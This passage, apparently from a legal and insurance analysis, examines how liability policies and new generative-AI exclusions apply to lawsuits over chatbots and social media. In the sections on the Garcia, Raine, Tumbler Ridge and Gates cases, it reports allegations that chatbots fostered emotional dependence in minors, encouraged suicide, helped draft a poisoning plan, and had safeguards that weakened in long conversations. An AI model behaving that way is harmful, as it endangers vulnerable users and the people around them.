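Meta asked Judge Rennie to reconsider in March 2026. Later that month a Los Angeles jury found the company negligent in the first of the California trials, and Meta argued that the verdict proved a reasonable jury could see its conduct as accidental. Rennie rejected this argument in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be negligent even if there was no accident, and that outside facts count only if the insurer could have known them when the company first asked for a defence.

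His order of 13 May also made the ruling final enough to appeal. It postponed Chubb's claim for repayment of the defence costs Chubb had already covered, because that claim would fail if Meta wins. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reported that Meta appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 11 June and that the suits could cost Meta, Snap, YouTube and others up to $400 billion. The appeal still appears to be pending. The Delaware court's decision will not bind California courts, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* cautions that Judge Rennie's ruling is one court's view of California law.

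Meanwhile, Meta must pay its own lawyers, which it can afford. *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) reported that 30 states went to trial in August seeking more than $1 trillion. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported a settlement in a separate trial in October.

Recamara also explains why plaintiffs will probably keep alleging deliberate design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from claims over what its users post, but generally not from claims over how the company built the platform. Alleging deliberate design therefore helps a plaintiff get past Section 230, but it also gives the insurer a reason to refuse coverage.

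Companies that sell AI may also have their insurance disputes heard in Delaware, where many of them, including OpenAI, are incorporated. Tae Andrews, who represents policyholders, told Flesch that a Delaware company whose insurer refuses cover may need to sue in its home state within weeks, before the insurer picks the court.

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In October that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that they designed the chatbots to seem human and to make children emotionally attached to them, and released them without proper safeguards for minors. The defendants argued that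 the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle her case and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms, so it is not publicly known whether an insurer contributed.

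Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and some employees and investors that August. According to the National Law Review's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to help with a suicide note, and they claim design defects, inadequate warnings and breaches of California's unfair competition law. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that, before he died, OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide.

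OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that the boy had broken its terms of use and got around its protections, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times. On the day the parents sued, it had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Later suits concerned a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school. Victims and relatives filed seven cases against OpenAI in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack, that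 a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team and closed the account instead. The suspect opened another. OpenAI disputes parts of this account, including who made the decision, but Altman has publicly apologised for the failure to report the account.

In November 2026 James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that his wife tried to poison him and that ChatGPT helped her write the plan (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police. In these ongoing cases, OpenAI and other developers argue that chatbot output is free speech, that product liability law does not apply to it, and that they are not directly responsible for their users' crimes.

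### Whether a chatbot is a product

The developers' second argument matters because manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful. If a chatbot is instead a service or a kind of publication, the family must prove negligence and may have no claim over the words themselves.

American law has not settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible property, or anything else distributed and used in a similar way. In 1991 a federal appeals court decided a case about a guide to wild mushrooms whose readers had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

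Later judges have tended to consider a program's parts separately when deciding whether it is a product. In 2023, the federal judge in California handling the social media cases assessed the platforms feature by feature and let some claims continue, including those over weak parental controls. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, but not so far as they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The case settled before an appeals court could review her ruling. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products.

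Judge Conway's distinction between an app and its words is hard to apply to chatbots. The lack of an age check is plainly a feature of the app, but a reply that encourages a suicidal boy is both expression and the output of malfunctioning software.

Whether the chatbot is a product also affects insurance coverage. A firm wants its CGL insurer to treat the claim as a product claim, because courts have long accepted that a hidden defect can cause an accident even when the firm sold the product deliberately. California's Supreme Court held this in the 1950s, in a case about defective doors that Meta cited without success. If the chatbot is a service, the insurer can invoke exclusions for professional work. In either case, the software exclusion CG 22 75 could defeat the claim, as the court held for Smartcop, and so could one of the new exclusions for generative AI.

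### Which chatbot claims look like accidents

OpenAI and Character Technologies have not published their liability policies, so the analysis below applies Judge Rennie's reasoning to a standard CGL policy under the law of California, where both companies are based.

| What the plaintiffs allege | Where | Does it look like an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| The company designed the chatbot to make users attached to it | Garcia, Raine | No, on the Meta reasoning |
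| The company relaxed its safety rules on purpose | Raine | No |
| Leaders decided against telling the police | Tumbler Ridge | Doubtful |
| A safeguard failed to work as the company intended | Raine | Yes, unless the company already knew of the fault |
| The chatbot gave an answer that nobody had foreseen | Raine, Gates | Probably |

The claims about attachment are almost the same as those against Meta. A developer gives a chatbot a warm personality and a memory of past conversations on purpose, and if it wants people to come back, dependence is a foreseeable result. The insurer's position may be stronger than in Meta's case, because a chatbot's developer cannot argue, as Meta could, that strangers wrote the harmful material.

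A safeguard that stops working is closer to the dropped chainsaw. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to steer suicidal users towards help, and the training lost its effect after hundreds of messages, nobody chose that result. The insurer would respond with the example of the builder and the damp concrete. Once a company knows that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and keeps selling the product, the next death looks like a known risk that it underestimated. The first such death might therefore count as an accident and the tenth might not, which gives developers a reason to put less in writing about how their safeguards fail.

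A chatbot's unforeseen answer raises a question that the Meta case did not, because Meta's algorithms delivered posts but did not write them. The policyholder can argue that a particular reply, which no engineer wrote or expected, is the "unforeseen happening" that the second part of the test requires. The insurer will respond that the happening must also be "independent", and that the output of the company's own model is not. The policyholder may have a stronger argument that the reply was a product defect, like the faulty doors, because a defect requires no outside event.

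The Tumbler Ridge suits fall between the precedents. An insurer would stress the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the police. OpenAI could cite the construction company case, where the hiring was just as conscious and the employee's crime still counted as an accident. But that case rested on carelessness in hiring and supervising the employee, whereas the plaintiffs say OpenAI's own safety team had warned it about this particular user.

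These distinctions matter less at the start of a suit than at the end. In California an insurer must defend an entire suit if the policy might cover any part of it. Nossaman's *Ninth Circuit Finds Bad Faith in Insurer's Refusal to Defend Mixed Allegations* (2026) describes a recent case in which a federal appeal court held that an insurer should have defended a suit that included plainly excluded allegations of sexual abuse, because other allegations were "conceivably covered". One credible allegation that a safeguard malfunctioned could require OpenAI's insurer to pay for its defence against all of the Raines' claims. Meta lost because, in Judge Rennie's reading, the thousands of complaints against it contained no such allegation.

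Plaintiffs' lawyers largely control whether the defendant's insurance covers a lawsuit, because they write the complaint. They have good reason to allege deliberate wrongdoing when suing a company as rich as OpenAI or Google, since the allegation angers juries and opens the way to punitive damages. But if the defendant is a start-up whose main asset is its insurance policy, the same allegation could leave the family with no source of payment, so a careful lawyer would allege a malfunction instead.

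### Self-inflicted harm and the other policies

Suicide does not by itself remove a claim from CGL coverage. The standard form excludes injury that is expected or intended "from the standpoint of the insured", and the insured is the software company, not the person who died. The victim's own act matters more to whether the company is liable. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a new cause that relieved everyone else of responsibility, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person or caused the mental illness that led to the death. If the family cannot overcome that rule, the company owes it nothing.

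Harm short of death is less certain to count as bodily injury. Many CGL policies define bodily injury as bodily injury, sickness or disease, and courts disagree about whether depression without physical symptoms qualifies. William Um, a policyholder lawyer, saw a small consolation in the Meta ruling because the presence of bodily injury in the suits was not in question.

In its September 2025 National Law Review article on the Raine case, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth argued that bodily injury is an old risk that existing CGL policies should cover even when AI is the cause. The firm also suggested directors' and officers' insurance for the claims against Altman and his colleagues. Judge Rennie's ruling five months later weakens the first argument, and directors' and officers' policies usually exclude bodily injury.

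A tech E&O policy covers negligent errors and does not require an accident, so the argument that defeated Meta would not defeat a claim under it. But it usually excludes bodily injury. A write-back like Philadelphia's or Embroker's could fill that gap, but both require a direct link between the firm's work and the injury. After a suicide or a shooting, the insurer would argue that the link was indirect because a person decided to act. Most E&O policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it.

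OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover and could pay many judgments without it, but smaller developers cannot. Suppose a start-up that sells a companion chatbot has $3 million in the bank, a CGL policy that pays up to $1 million for each accident and $2 million a year, and an ordinary tech E&O policy. Two families sue over separate deaths. Each suit costs $1 million to defend, and each family wins $5 million. If the CGL insurer accepts both claims, it pays the defence costs on top of its limits, and the families share $5 million, with $2 million from the insurer and $3 million from the firm. If the CGL insurer refuses because the design was deliberate, and the tech E&O insurer refuses because the claims are for bodily injury, the firm spends $2 million on its defence and the families share its remaining $1 million.

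## The 2026 generative AI exclusions in general liability policies

Meta's insurers had to argue about what the company intended and foresaw. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to avoid that argument by using ISO endorsements that remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. If a chatbot developer's CGL policy includes the broadest of these endorsements, the insurer can refuse a claim over a user's death even if everyone agrees that the death was an accident.

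ISO published the forms in July 2025. Insurers had asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association, the Big "I" (IIABA). Each insurer decides whether to attach them, and to which policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that about 82 per cent of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, so even an optional form could spread widely.

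### What each form removes

| Form | Policy it attaches to | Bodily injury and property damage | Libel, privacy and similar claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Still covered | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations policy | Removed | Never part of this policy |

Only CG 40 47 excludes physical harm involving generative AI from an ordinary CGL policy. CG 40 48 does not affect a burned customer's claim. Both forms have "Generative Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, so a buyer reading a list of endorsements has to check the form number.

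ISO wrote CG 35 08 for a separate policy that some firms buy to insure only their products and completed work. Trade articles often describe it as removing cover for a contractor's finished jobs, but a contractor with a normal CGL policy loses that cover through CG 40 47, which excludes all physical harm arising from generative AI, whether it happens during the job or years later.

CG 40 47 has no exceptions, unlike the CGL's data exclusion and the London property clause LMA 5400. It also ends the insurer's duty to defend any suit that falls wholly within it, so the firm has to pay its own lawyers.

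PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which prints the three forms in full, explains that ISO's general liability policies were not written with this kind of harm in mind and that the endorsements clarify the intent. It adds that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded the harm before. The lack of an earlier exclusion helps a firm whose policy has no such endorsement. Its insurer will find it hard to argue that the policy never covered generative AI when ISO had to write a new form to remove that coverage.

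### A chatbot, a camera and a robot

ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples. Verisk based the wording on definitions from government and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate.

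The CG 40 47 exclusion plainly applies to chatbots. If a chatbot's instructions lead someone to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure them, the exclusion removes the developer's general liability cover for that injury.

A camera that inspects brake discs on a production line is harder to classify. It has learned from data, but it only marks each disc as sound or cracked. The insurer could call the mark a "response" to the picture and point out that the list of examples is open-ended. The manufacturer would answer that every machine learning system responds to its input in that sense, so the insurer's reading would make the word "generative" redundant. The Big "I" article supports the manufacturer, since it distinguishes ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates something new. A court that reads exclusions narrowly should agree with the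 manufacturer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains insurers' fear of AI with the example of a vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. Insurers would probably still have to pay for that accident under ISO's exclusion.

Whether the exclusion applies could depend on which model the camera uses. Some inspection systems now run on general-purpose models that can describe a picture in words. The definition depends on what a system can do, so an insurer could call such a camera generative even if the factory limits its output to "sound" or "cracked". Factories may not know which model their supplier used, and two of them could make the same mistake with cameras that look identical but only one would be insured.

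A language model that steers a warehouse robot turns an instruction such as "put the pallet on the top shelf" into commands for the arm. The model is generative, and the commands are text or code. If the arm hits a worker, the exclusion applies because the injury arises out of the system, even though the text or code did not injure the worker directly. The robot's maker would have a better argument for coverage if the arm had fallen because a bolt sheared, since that would have happened whatever was steering it.

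The exclusions may apply even when a product has no AI in it. Suppose a programmer used a generative AI coding assistant to write the software for an ordinary battery charger, and one faulty line from the assistant caused a fire. *The AI Coverage Gap*, a note by the law firm Lathrop GPM, warns that incidental use of generative AI may be enough to trigger an exclusion, and that it may not matter whether the insured business built the tool or got it from someone else.

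### Berkley's wider wording

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a broader exclusion in 2025 that it calls "absolute". The exclusion's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments".

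| System | ISO's definition | Berkley's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Fits | Fits |
| Camera that only sorts parts | Probably does not fit | Fits |
| Robot steered by a language model | Fits | Fits |
| Battery controller trained on charging data | Probably does not fit | Fits |

The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, so it includes a supplier's AI and AI use that a plaintiff only alleges. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion applies to a customer's failure to notice that content came from someone else's AI.

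Berkley wrote its AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers' and fiduciary policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Those policies usually exclude bodily injury already, so most firms lose no cover for physical harm. But a software firm that has bought a write-back for bodily injury in its tech E&O policy could lose that cover. If its CGL policy also had CG 40 47, the firm would have no cover under either policy for an injury its AI caused.

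Other insurers have written their own definitions. According to the blog Policyholder Pulse, some definitions name specific products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Bard. Such lists can become outdated quickly, since Google dropped the name Bard in 2024.

### How courts read "arising out of"

Courts in most American states read the phrase broadly. They require "only a causal connection rather than direct causation", according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Many ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the excluded thing.

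A 2005 Florida Supreme Court decision shows how broadly a court can read an exclusion for injury "arising out of" something. Cities had sued a gun maker over gun violence, and the company's policy excluded injury arising out of its products. The court held that the exclusion applied even though criminals had fired the guns. It said the link between the product and the injury had to be more than a coincidence, but the product did not have to be the legal cause.

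Insurers could have chosen a narrower phrase than "arising out of". In 2004 the Supreme Court of Texas held that "due to" requires a closer causal link than "arising out of", which requires only but-for causation. The case concerned an exclusion for injury "due to" professional services, in a dispute over patients who had caught hepatitis from a contaminated anaesthetic. Jones Day advises companies to negotiate the removal of "arising out of" from any AI exclusion, and the Texas case suggests that the effort is worthwhile.

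Policyholders can rely on the narrow reading of exclusions that helped Merck and, in some states, on a rule that protects cover when an insured cause and an excluded one combine. In a 1973 California case, a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol. While he was hunting from his car, the car hit a bump and the gun went off, wounding a passenger. His home insurance excluded injury arising out of the use of a car, but the state's Supreme Court made the insurer pay because tampering with the trigger was careless in itself and had nothing to do with driving.

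No one knows yet how judges will apply these rules to AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no leading case on the new exclusions.

### One estimate and one wall

Contractors use AI mostly for paperwork. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a survey by the software company ServiceTitan in which 24 per cent used AI to estimate costs and 22 per cent to manage bids. In the same article, Matt Levin, of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, warned that using AI for a single estimate could cause the exclusion to apply to a later claim.

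Suppose a contractor uses AI once, to estimate the materials for a brick wall. The wall falls on a passer-by, and a court values the injuries at $4 million. The contractor has $600,000 of assets, a $1 million CGL policy and a $5 million umbrella policy. The umbrella policy pays once the CGL limit runs out and follows the CGL's terms, including its exclusions. If CG 40 47 is attached to the CGL policy and applies, both insurers can refuse the claim.

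| AI exclusion in force | CGL insurer pays | Umbrella insurer pays | Contractor pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or CG 40 48 | $1 million | $3 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| CG 40 47 | Nothing | Nothing | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| An exclusion in the umbrella policy only | $1 million | Nothing | $600,000 | $1.6 million |

With CG 40 47, the victim gets 15 per cent of the damages if the contractor spends nothing on lawyers. The contractor has no insurer to defend it, though, and if it spends $200,000 on the case, it has $400,000 left to pay the victim. In the middle row, the contractor is also ruined, even though it bought $6 million of cover.

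Whether the exclusion applies depends on why the wall fell. The injured person has to prove that the contractor's carelessness caused the collapse, and can do so without mentioning AI. The insurer then has to prove that the estimating tool met ISO's definition of generative AI and that the injury arose out of it. The contractor would try to show that something else brought the wall down.

- **The AI counted too few ties.** The drawings called for 190 steel ties to hold the bricks to the frame. The AI listed 90, and the crew bought and fitted 90. The insurer has a strong case almost anywhere. It can make the same argument if a member of staff checked the list, as Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, points out about AI-assisted drawings.
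- **The AI got the paint wrong.** The estimate included too little paint, and the wall fell because a bricklayer left it without props on a windy night. The contractor used AI on the job, but the AI had no part in the collapse, so the exclusion should not apply.
- **The AI allowed too little time.** The estimate gave the crew six days for eight days' work, and the foreman took the props away early to catch up. Without the estimate he might have waited. A Florida court would probably apply the exclusion, while a stricter one might decide that the foreman's choice was the real cause.

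An insurer might even argue that the contractor won the job only because the AI priced it so low. That connection is probably too weak even in Florida, where it must be more than a coincidence. If too few ties and missing props both contributed to the wall's collapse, a California court could find that the missing props fall outside the exclusion's filed trigger and require the insurer to pay.

As in the chatbot suits, the insurer may owe a defence if only some of the allegations fall within the exclusion, a point that ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* also makes. A victim's lawyer who knows about the exclusion would focus the complaint on ties and props and leave the software out. Leaving it out is harder if the victim also wants to sue the company that sold the estimating tool, because that case depends on proving that the AI's mistake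 caused the collapse. The contractor's insurer could use the same evidence to refuse payment.

Most such cases would settle. If both sides thought the exclusion had an even chance of applying, the claim would be worth about $2.3 million, halfway between $4 million and $600,000. A victim who settled for that would receive $1.7 million less because of the exclusion, even though no court had applied it.

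### How many policies have the exclusion

Nobody has published the number of policies that contain generative AI exclusions. The most detailed count is of regulatory filings. Insurers licensed by a state generally have to file their policy forms with its regulator, and Trades Coverage searched those filings for generative AI exclusions. It found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes reports that new filings peaked at 413 a month by February.

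Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors and gains if they worry about their existing cover, although anyone can check the filings. A bigger problem is that each record shows only that an insurer may use an exclusion for one type of policy in one state. The insurer might attach it to 50,000 policies there or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 records, but they cannot support that headline. The count includes records for umbrella, small business, and errors and omissions policies as well as CGL. It may miss many exclusions used by "surplus lines" insurers, which take on unusual risks and are mostly exempt from form filing rules. Some of these insurers were using AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect.

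The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may want the option in case claims start to arrive, or may plan to use it only for risky customers. The article covers a webinar by Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings. Insuraviews found that seven insurers had made more than 60 per cent of the generative AI filings, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone had made almost 28 per cent. About 40 per cent of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies. If insurers use those exclusions, the first serious injuries will tend to look like the last row of the contractor's table, where only the first million is insured.

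Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Before they took effect, George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells a policy for generative AI losses, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately, which is faster adoption than the evidence supports.

### What regulators approved and refused

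State regulators have allowed most of the exclusions. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that they approved more than 80 per cent of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41 per cent, but regulators had rejected less than 1 per cent outright. The gap probably reflects filings still pending in April, and perhaps states with "file-and-use" laws, where an insurer can use a form unless the regulator objects in time.

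AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that related claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times.

When regulators did refuse a form, Insuraviews gave four reasons:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- It defined generative AI badly or not at all.
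- It removed the duty to defend.
- It conflicted with a new state law on AI.

In *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh reproduce a broad professional liability exclusion. It begins "The insurer will not defend any claims", names bodily injury, and applies to claims related "in whole, or in part" to any use of AI. They point out that an insurer could use it to deny coverage even where a person made the final decision.

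Three of the four objections concern drafting, and none concerns whether an injured person would still be paid. An Insuraviews presenter thought regulators saw the exclusions as "a standard risk management tool". Lloyd's at least made its underwriters choose between covering and excluding cyber losses in 2019, whereas American regulators have approved a clause that an insurer can attach to one contractor's policy and leave off another's.

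### The dispute over whether insurers need them

Insurers argue that they cannot sell cover for a risk they have not priced, and there are few past claims over injuries from generative AI on which to base a premium. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's analysis, lists their other concerns, including the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems and the chance of large-scale harm. Lam argues that if underwriters could not exclude a risk, they "might just walk away" from the customer altogether. That is believable for a start-up selling companion chatbots, and a CGL policy with the exclusion would still cover the start-up if a visitor tripped in its office.

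CG 40 47 applies the same exclusion to a chatbot company and a contractor who uses a chatbot, but the argument for it is much weaker for the contractor. Insurers have decades of claims over falling walls, and miscounting wall ties is a familiar mistake whether a person or software makes it. Accumulation could matter if one estimating tool made the same error on hundreds of sites, but an insurer could ask which tools its customers use and limit its total exposure to any one of them.

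Brokers and policyholders' lawyers object mainly to how broad the exclusions are. Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) predicted disputes over ordinary injuries that "happen to have an arguable nexus to an AI algorithm's operation". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that where AI is part of an existing risk it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has reason to dislike exclusions. But its chief executive, John Doyle, also noted that there had been very few claims so far. The lack of claims explains why insurers cannot price the risk, though it also gives them little evidence that the risk is large.

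Policyholders also complain that they have no established market for buying back the lost cover, as they do for cyber. Rosanes reports that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer sells a product that replaces the cover the AI exclusions remove. Some specialist insurers sell AI policies, but a contractor who thinks of AI as office software has little reason to look for one.

Clients who hire contractors may not notice the exclusion. Gallagher warns that many public agencies require a standard commercial general liability policy because they assume it covers injury and property damage. A contractor whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion can meet a requirement like the Port of Seattle's $1 million limit and still have no cover for injury or property damage arising from generative AI.

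The exclusion gives policyholders an uneven incentive to be careful. A contractor who knows about it might keep AI away from anything structural, or have an engineer check every quantity. The engineer's check might prevent the collapse, but it would not restore cover if the wall fell anyway, and records of the AI's work, like the steel mill's logs, would help the insurer refuse the claim. The contractor therefore has an incentive to delete the records, which costs less than hiring the engineer. Jones Day suggests asking for an exception for incidental use or for bodily injury, which would remove that incentive. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to keep the cover only for customers whose AI use is disclosed and auditable. The contractor would then need the records to get the $4 million paid.

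## New policies written for AI losses

A firm whose CGL insurer has attached an AI exclusion can look for a policy that expressly covers AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold one kind since 2018, and Leung and colleagues listed 14 such products and endorsements in May 2026. Most cover financial losses from a bad output or a data leak. Two expressly cover injuries, but their limits are far below those of the largest AI policies.

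### What each product pays for

Munich Re's aiSure backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. If a vendor guarantees a factory that its camera will catch 99 per cent of cracked brake discs, and the camera catches only 95 per cent, the vendor owes the factory the agreed sum and Munich Re covers it. A motorist whose brakes fail because the camera missed a cracked disc has no such guarantee, and nothing in Munich Re's public description suggests that it would pay the motorist.

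Armilla, a start-up that underwrites on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, launched its AI liability policy with one of them, Chaucer, in April 2025. The risks listed in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* include damage to third parties' property but not bodily injury. Armilla (2026) also announced that the policy "now extends to include traditional General Liability coverages", which would ordinarily include injuries, but it gave only property damage as an example. A buyer would have to check the contract to see whether it covers injuries.

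Payment also depends on the AI system "underperforming", according to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*. In one of the company's examples, the policy pays because a purchasing agent's accuracy fell below a figure set in advance. A battery controller that charged 99.9 per cent of batteries safely could meet such a target and still start a fire while charging one of the others. The insurer might then argue that the controller had performed as promised.

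The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the highest limit, $50 million, and combines insurance with a safety standard and an audit. The examples in Fortune (2025) are a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and an assistant that misquotes tax information. AIUC's public materials do not make clear whether an injured person could collect.

Testudo, another start-up backed by Lloyd's insurers, does cover injuries and property damage, but only from generative AI. Atrium, one of those insurers, gives the limit as $9.25 million per customer, about what Cruise paid one pedestrian. Founder Shield, a broker, describes a generative AI policy under which the cost of defending a claim also comes out of the limit.

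HSB, a Munich Re company, covers injuries and property damage from a small firm's use of AI. It sells the cover through partner insurers, which add it to their own business policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. This comes close to the licensed replacement that Rosanes could not find, but the limits are small. Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* that partner insurers have full authority to underwrite limits up to $100,000. HSB gives the example of an AI cleaning robot that hits a shopper, and a badly broken hip could cost more than $100,000.

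CFC has instead added AI wording to seven of its existing policy lines, including tech E&O, professional liability and cyber. The cyber insurer Coalition did something similar in December 2026. Its head of cyber underwriting, Michael Phillips, told Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) that he opposed "carving out AI liability into a separate policy". Keeping AI cover in existing policies avoids disputes between two insurers over a customer's financial loss, but it does little for someone with a physical injury, which tech E&O and cyber policies usually exclude.

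Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized firms, is offering a separate AI liability policy from January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that its trigger is an "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without required approval or producing an unsafe output.

| Cover | Trigger | Limit | Bodily injury | Property damage | Known restrictions |
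|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Model performs worse than its vendor guaranteed | Set for each guarantee | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Pays on guarantees to customers |
| Armilla | AI system underperforms | $25m; $5m per model | Not listed | Covered | May not pay if the system met its target |
| AIUC | AI agent causes harm | $50m | Unclear | Unclear | Linked to an audit |
| Testudo | Reliance on, or interaction with, generative AI output | $9.25m | Covered | Covered | Generative AI only; claims-made |
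| CFC's added wording | AI error within an existing policy | That policy's limit | Usually excluded | Usually excluded | The existing policy's exclusions |
| HSB | Firm's use of AI | $100,000 without referral to HSB | Covered | Covered | Sold only through partner insurers |
| Cowbell | "AI Incident" | Not announced | May be covered | May be covered | Harm must come from reliance on AI output or an "autonomous digital action" |

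The table relies on product pages, announcements and trade reports because insurers generally do not publish the contracts. The contracts' full lists of exclusions are therefore unknown.

The payout for the warehouse fire would depend heavily on the policy's trigger. If the charging controller ran on a language model and the software firm's CGL insurer used CG 40 47 to refuse the $2.5 million claim, Armilla's policy might pay the neighbour's $1.8 million but not the driver's $700,000. HSB's cover would pay 4 per cent of the total, if it applied at all to a firm that sells AI.

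Testudo's cover fits best. The company says it matches ISO's exclusion, according to American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, but the published descriptions differ. ISO excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, while Testudo covers harm "resulting from reliance on, or interaction with" the AI's output, as the Big "I" quotes it. The driver neither relied on the controller nor interacted with it. The warehouse did, and a court would probably accept that as enough, but the insurer could argue otherwise, which it could not do if the policy used ISO's wording.

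### The study of 55 threats and 26 products

The comparison by Leung and colleagues covers this market as a whole, with 26 items made up of the 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately classed each item's coverage of each threat as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, and settled disagreements by discussion.

For 969 of the 1,430 pairs, the insurer had no public position. Among the other 461, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53 per cent, were silent in 28 per cent and excluded it in 20 per cent. The study also found that insurers specialise. Munich Re concentrates on model drift, the loss of a model's accuracy as the world changes, while others focus on false answers, copyright or faked videos.

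The 53 per cent figure is based on insurers' public statements, not on the claims they pay. If a product page named "hallucination", meaning a confident false answer, the researchers counted the threat as covered without seeing the contract. They call the result an upper limit. They also leaned towards finding cover when they assessed exclusions, counting the ISO forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, although the words "arising out of" could exclude many more.

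The study is also weak on physical harm because it classifies threats by cause rather than consequence. It counts a hallucination that invents a refund policy and one that recommends a fatal dose as the same threat. AIUC therefore scores highest, with 44 threats covered, without any public statement on bodily injury. HSB promises to pay for injuries but scores for almost nothing except copyright infringement.

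A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the incidents. Only three covered fraud using faked video or audio, the most common type of recent incident. Insurers seem to have started with failures they could measure and price, though the paper counted incidents, not insurance claims.

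### Why the limits are low

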